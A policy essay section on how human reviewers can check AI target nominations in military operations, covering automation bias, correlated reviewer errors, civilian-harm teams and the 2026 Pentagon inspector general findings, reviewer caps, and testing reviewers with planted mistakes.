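A second reviewer can catch what the first missed through tiredness, haste or an early wrong guess. If each reviewer alone catches 70 of 100 wrong nominations, and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 21 of the 30 that the first let through, leaving nine.

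In practice, two reviewers' misses are usually related. Suppose 20 of the 100 mistakes come from a database that both reviewers trust, so neither can catch them. Each still catches 70, all from the other 80. Together they miss about 21, compared with 9 if their misses were unrelated. The result could be worse if the second reviewer also sees that the first has approved the target. In the simulated flights that Skitka and Mosier's team studied, two-person crews missed problems the automation hadn't flagged, and followed its wrong advice, as often as people working alone.

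For a review to be independent, the second reviewer should therefore not see the first verdict and should start from different evidence where possible. For the yard, one analyst could work from the drone footage while another looked up who rents the place and what they repair there.

Armed forces sometimes set up a red team, a group that challenges a plan and looks for other explanations. Its members have permission to doubt, which a junior analyst may feel they lack. But any second check takes time and can block strikes on real targets. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of real targets, independently of each other, and either can block a strike, together they will reject nearly 10% of them.

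### Teams that look for civilians

Civilian-harm teams look for civilians whom an officer searching for launchers may overlook. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to build this expertise across the department.

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reported in May 2026 that the department had mostly completed more than half of the plan's objectives by February 2025, but had fully completed none by the deadline at the end of September 2025. In February 2025, senior officials had proposed closing or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports the military commands. The defense secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped. The Intercept (2026) gives the centre's staff numbers from a separate report, and two defence officials confirmed them.

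| | What the Pentagon had built | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Senior steering committee | Seven meetings from December 2022 to December 2024 | No further meetings by September 2025 |
| Shared system for civilian-harm data | On track to open in October 2025 | The Army stopped funding it |
| Red-team school | First course in autumn 2023 | The Army halted funding for instructors |
| Center of Excellence | 40 staff in January 2025 | Nine by the end of the year |
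| Specialists at the commands | Posts in most commands | Many left or moved to other jobs |

The failure had other causes besides the cuts. At least 14 parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee didn't decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. The inspector general also doubted that the Joint Staff had done enough to standardise the words that analysts and operators use for degrees of certainty, a finding the Joint Staff disputed. Commands still needed standard training on cognitive bias, partly because most had not carried out strikes recently.

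The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes this as a finding of actual violations. The under secretary for policy rejected the inspector general's call for a compliance plan, replying that the centre still had full-time staff and so met the law. Both of the inspector general's recommendations were unresolved when the report came out.

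Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands warned that losing these people raises the risk of civilian deaths and failed strikes. These officials are well placed to judge, but the inspector general examined whether the department had carried out its plan, not whether the teams had saved lives. In 2024, Congress's audit office recommended measuring the plan's effects, but the department disagreed. The case for the teams therefore rests on the questions they ask and on expert opinion. However, the teams cost little. Even at full strength, the centre had 40 people, while Maven now has more than 100,000 users.

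### Limits on numbers and freedom to refuse

Limiting the number of nominations per reviewer reduces the time pressure that commanders themselves create. With a cap of 40 in an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has an average of 12 minutes for each nomination, and a list of 1,000 needs 25 reviewers. If only ten are on duty, 600 nominations go unreviewed that shift. Some of those will be real launchers that keep firing, so a force would need an exception for urgent threats. Commanders could also evade the cap by combining several buildings into one nomination.

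Reviewers must also be able to refuse a target. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that requiring long justifications from people who disagree with a system makes its answer the default. One remedy is to require as much written justification for approving a target as for rejecting it. Another is to let any reviewer send a case back once for more evidence, without proving that the target is wrong. A rule that a warning triggers a check, when time allows, would have given more weight to the warning from the officer on the Vincennes who suspected that the aircraft was an airliner.

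The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. In the flight-simulator study by Skitka's team, accountability helped only when people had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy, not when they had to answer for a different part of the task. An officer who has to answer for the number of targets approved has little reason to look for mistakes.

Retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell described to Air & Space Forces Magazine a refusal that worked out well. In 2010 he was flying one of two F-16s over an Afghan town from which fighters were shooting at an American convoy. He believed the rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and the other pilot held back because civilians were nearby. The convoy wasn't taking serious losses, and a gunship better suited to the job arrived 15 minutes later. A targeting officer will find it harder to refuse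 if a superior is waiting for the list and sees every rejection as a delay. Even if formal rules forbid punishing the officer for refusing, they can't easily prevent a poor performance report a year later.

### Testing reviewers with planted mistakes

Armed forces could test which of these remedies work by planting known errors among the target nominations that reviewers check. Airports already do something similar, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In targeting, a separate team would have to remove each planted case before it could reach anyone who could carry out a strike.

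Suppose the staff plant 60 wrong nominations and the reviewers catch 42, a catch rate of 70%. Because 60 is a small sample, the true rate could be higher or lower. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 60, or about 0.059. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 82%. If the software makes 50 mistakes of the same kinds each day, the reviewers probably let between 9 and 21 of them through.

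The overall rate can hide a weakness. Perhaps 30 of the planted cases were wrong labels (commission errors), of which reviewers caught 27, and the other 30 were protected buildings that the software had failed to mark (omissions), of which they caught 15. The combined rate is still 70%, even though the reviewers missed half of the omissions. The staff should also include correct nominations, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 60 mistakes.

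Approval rates don't measure how well reviewers catch wrong targets. Two reviewers could each receive the same 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, and each approve 95%. One might reject 35 wrong targets and 15 real ones, letting 15 mistakes through. The other might barely look and reject 50 at random, which on average would catch only two or three of the wrong targets and let 47 or 48 through.

The tests have to resemble ordinary work, because reviewers will look harder than usual if they know they are being tested or if half the cases are wrong. If one in every 100 nominations contains a planted mistake, a reviewer who handles 50 nominations a day would take 120 working days to see 60 planted mistakes, although a team of ten could together see that many in 12. Finding out whether a new screen design raises the catch rate from 70% to 80% would take about 290 planted mistakes with the old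 design and another 290 with the new one. Test designers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of. Before Minab, they might not have included a school with an outdated military label.

Planted mistakes can also improve review directly. Reviewers who learn straight away what they missed get feedback that real strikes rarely provide. They also have more reason to keep looking, because odd details turn out to matter more often.

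### What states have promised

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched by the United States in 2023, calls for states to train people who use or approve the use of military AI. The training should help them understand the technology's capabilities and limits, so that they can make sound judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It sets no standard for how good the training must be and does not require states to test whether the training works.

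The draft text from the UN talks on autonomous weapons asks states to detect and correct automation bias, and the chair has revised it several times since 2024. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. They also have a narrower scope than the declaration and exclude most decision-support systems, so even a binding treaty might not apply to most target nominations.

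Both texts treat automation bias mainly as something to correct in the people who operate a system. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that this puts too much weight on the last person in the process, who may be "ornamental rather than meaningful", and draws attention away from earlier stages such as data preparation. The inspector general's report shows that practice can fall well short of even the modest promise. The country that launched the declaration still lacked standard bias training across its commands, and its army had stopped paying red-team instructors.

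### Can review work at machine speed?

Most of these remedies slow review, and some people think that makes them useless. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that no military can keep its current model of oversight and also get the full advantage of AI targeting. It treats the 86 seconds between strikes on the first day in Iran as the time available for each decision.

But reviewers can work in parallel. If each of 1,000 targets needs an hour, 125 people can check them all in one eight-hour shift, which is about one reviewer for every 800 Maven users. Finding that many qualified people would be hard, though far from impossible, and staff often prepare target lists before a war begins. The objection is stronger for a launcher that appears on a road and may vanish in five minutes, because extra reviewers can't make a drone arrive sooner. It is also stronger in a war between great powers. Retired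 Lieutenant General David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a war with China could involve tens of thousands of targets a day. He thinks tools for checking civilian harm would not apply to many of them because they would be hardened military sites far from civilians, but this is true only if the sites have been identified correctly.

The essay recommends using AI as a red team that continuously tests each nomination against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It could search the records on the repair yard for evidence of drilling work while the analyst studied the picture. It would help little if it shared the database and assumptions of the system it was checking, and reviewers might come to assume that a nomination is sound whenever the software flags no problem. Planted mistakes would show whether the red team catches errors that people miss.

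Some judgements would still need a person with time to think. In the essay's example, a commander responsible for many deaths is in a building that a force could lawfully strike, but he is in secret talks that might lead to a ceasefire. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The essay urges allied governments to agree, before they fully integrate the systems, on which judgements people must make.

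A redesign could also direct human attention to the choices that shape the whole target list. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can make existing failures worse by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. If so, senior officers may prevent more mistakes by spending an hour on the cut-off score, the age of the databases or the number of targets for the first day than by spending it on one target's file. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A pause would give staff time to search the remaining files for the fault that caused the harm before the next strike.
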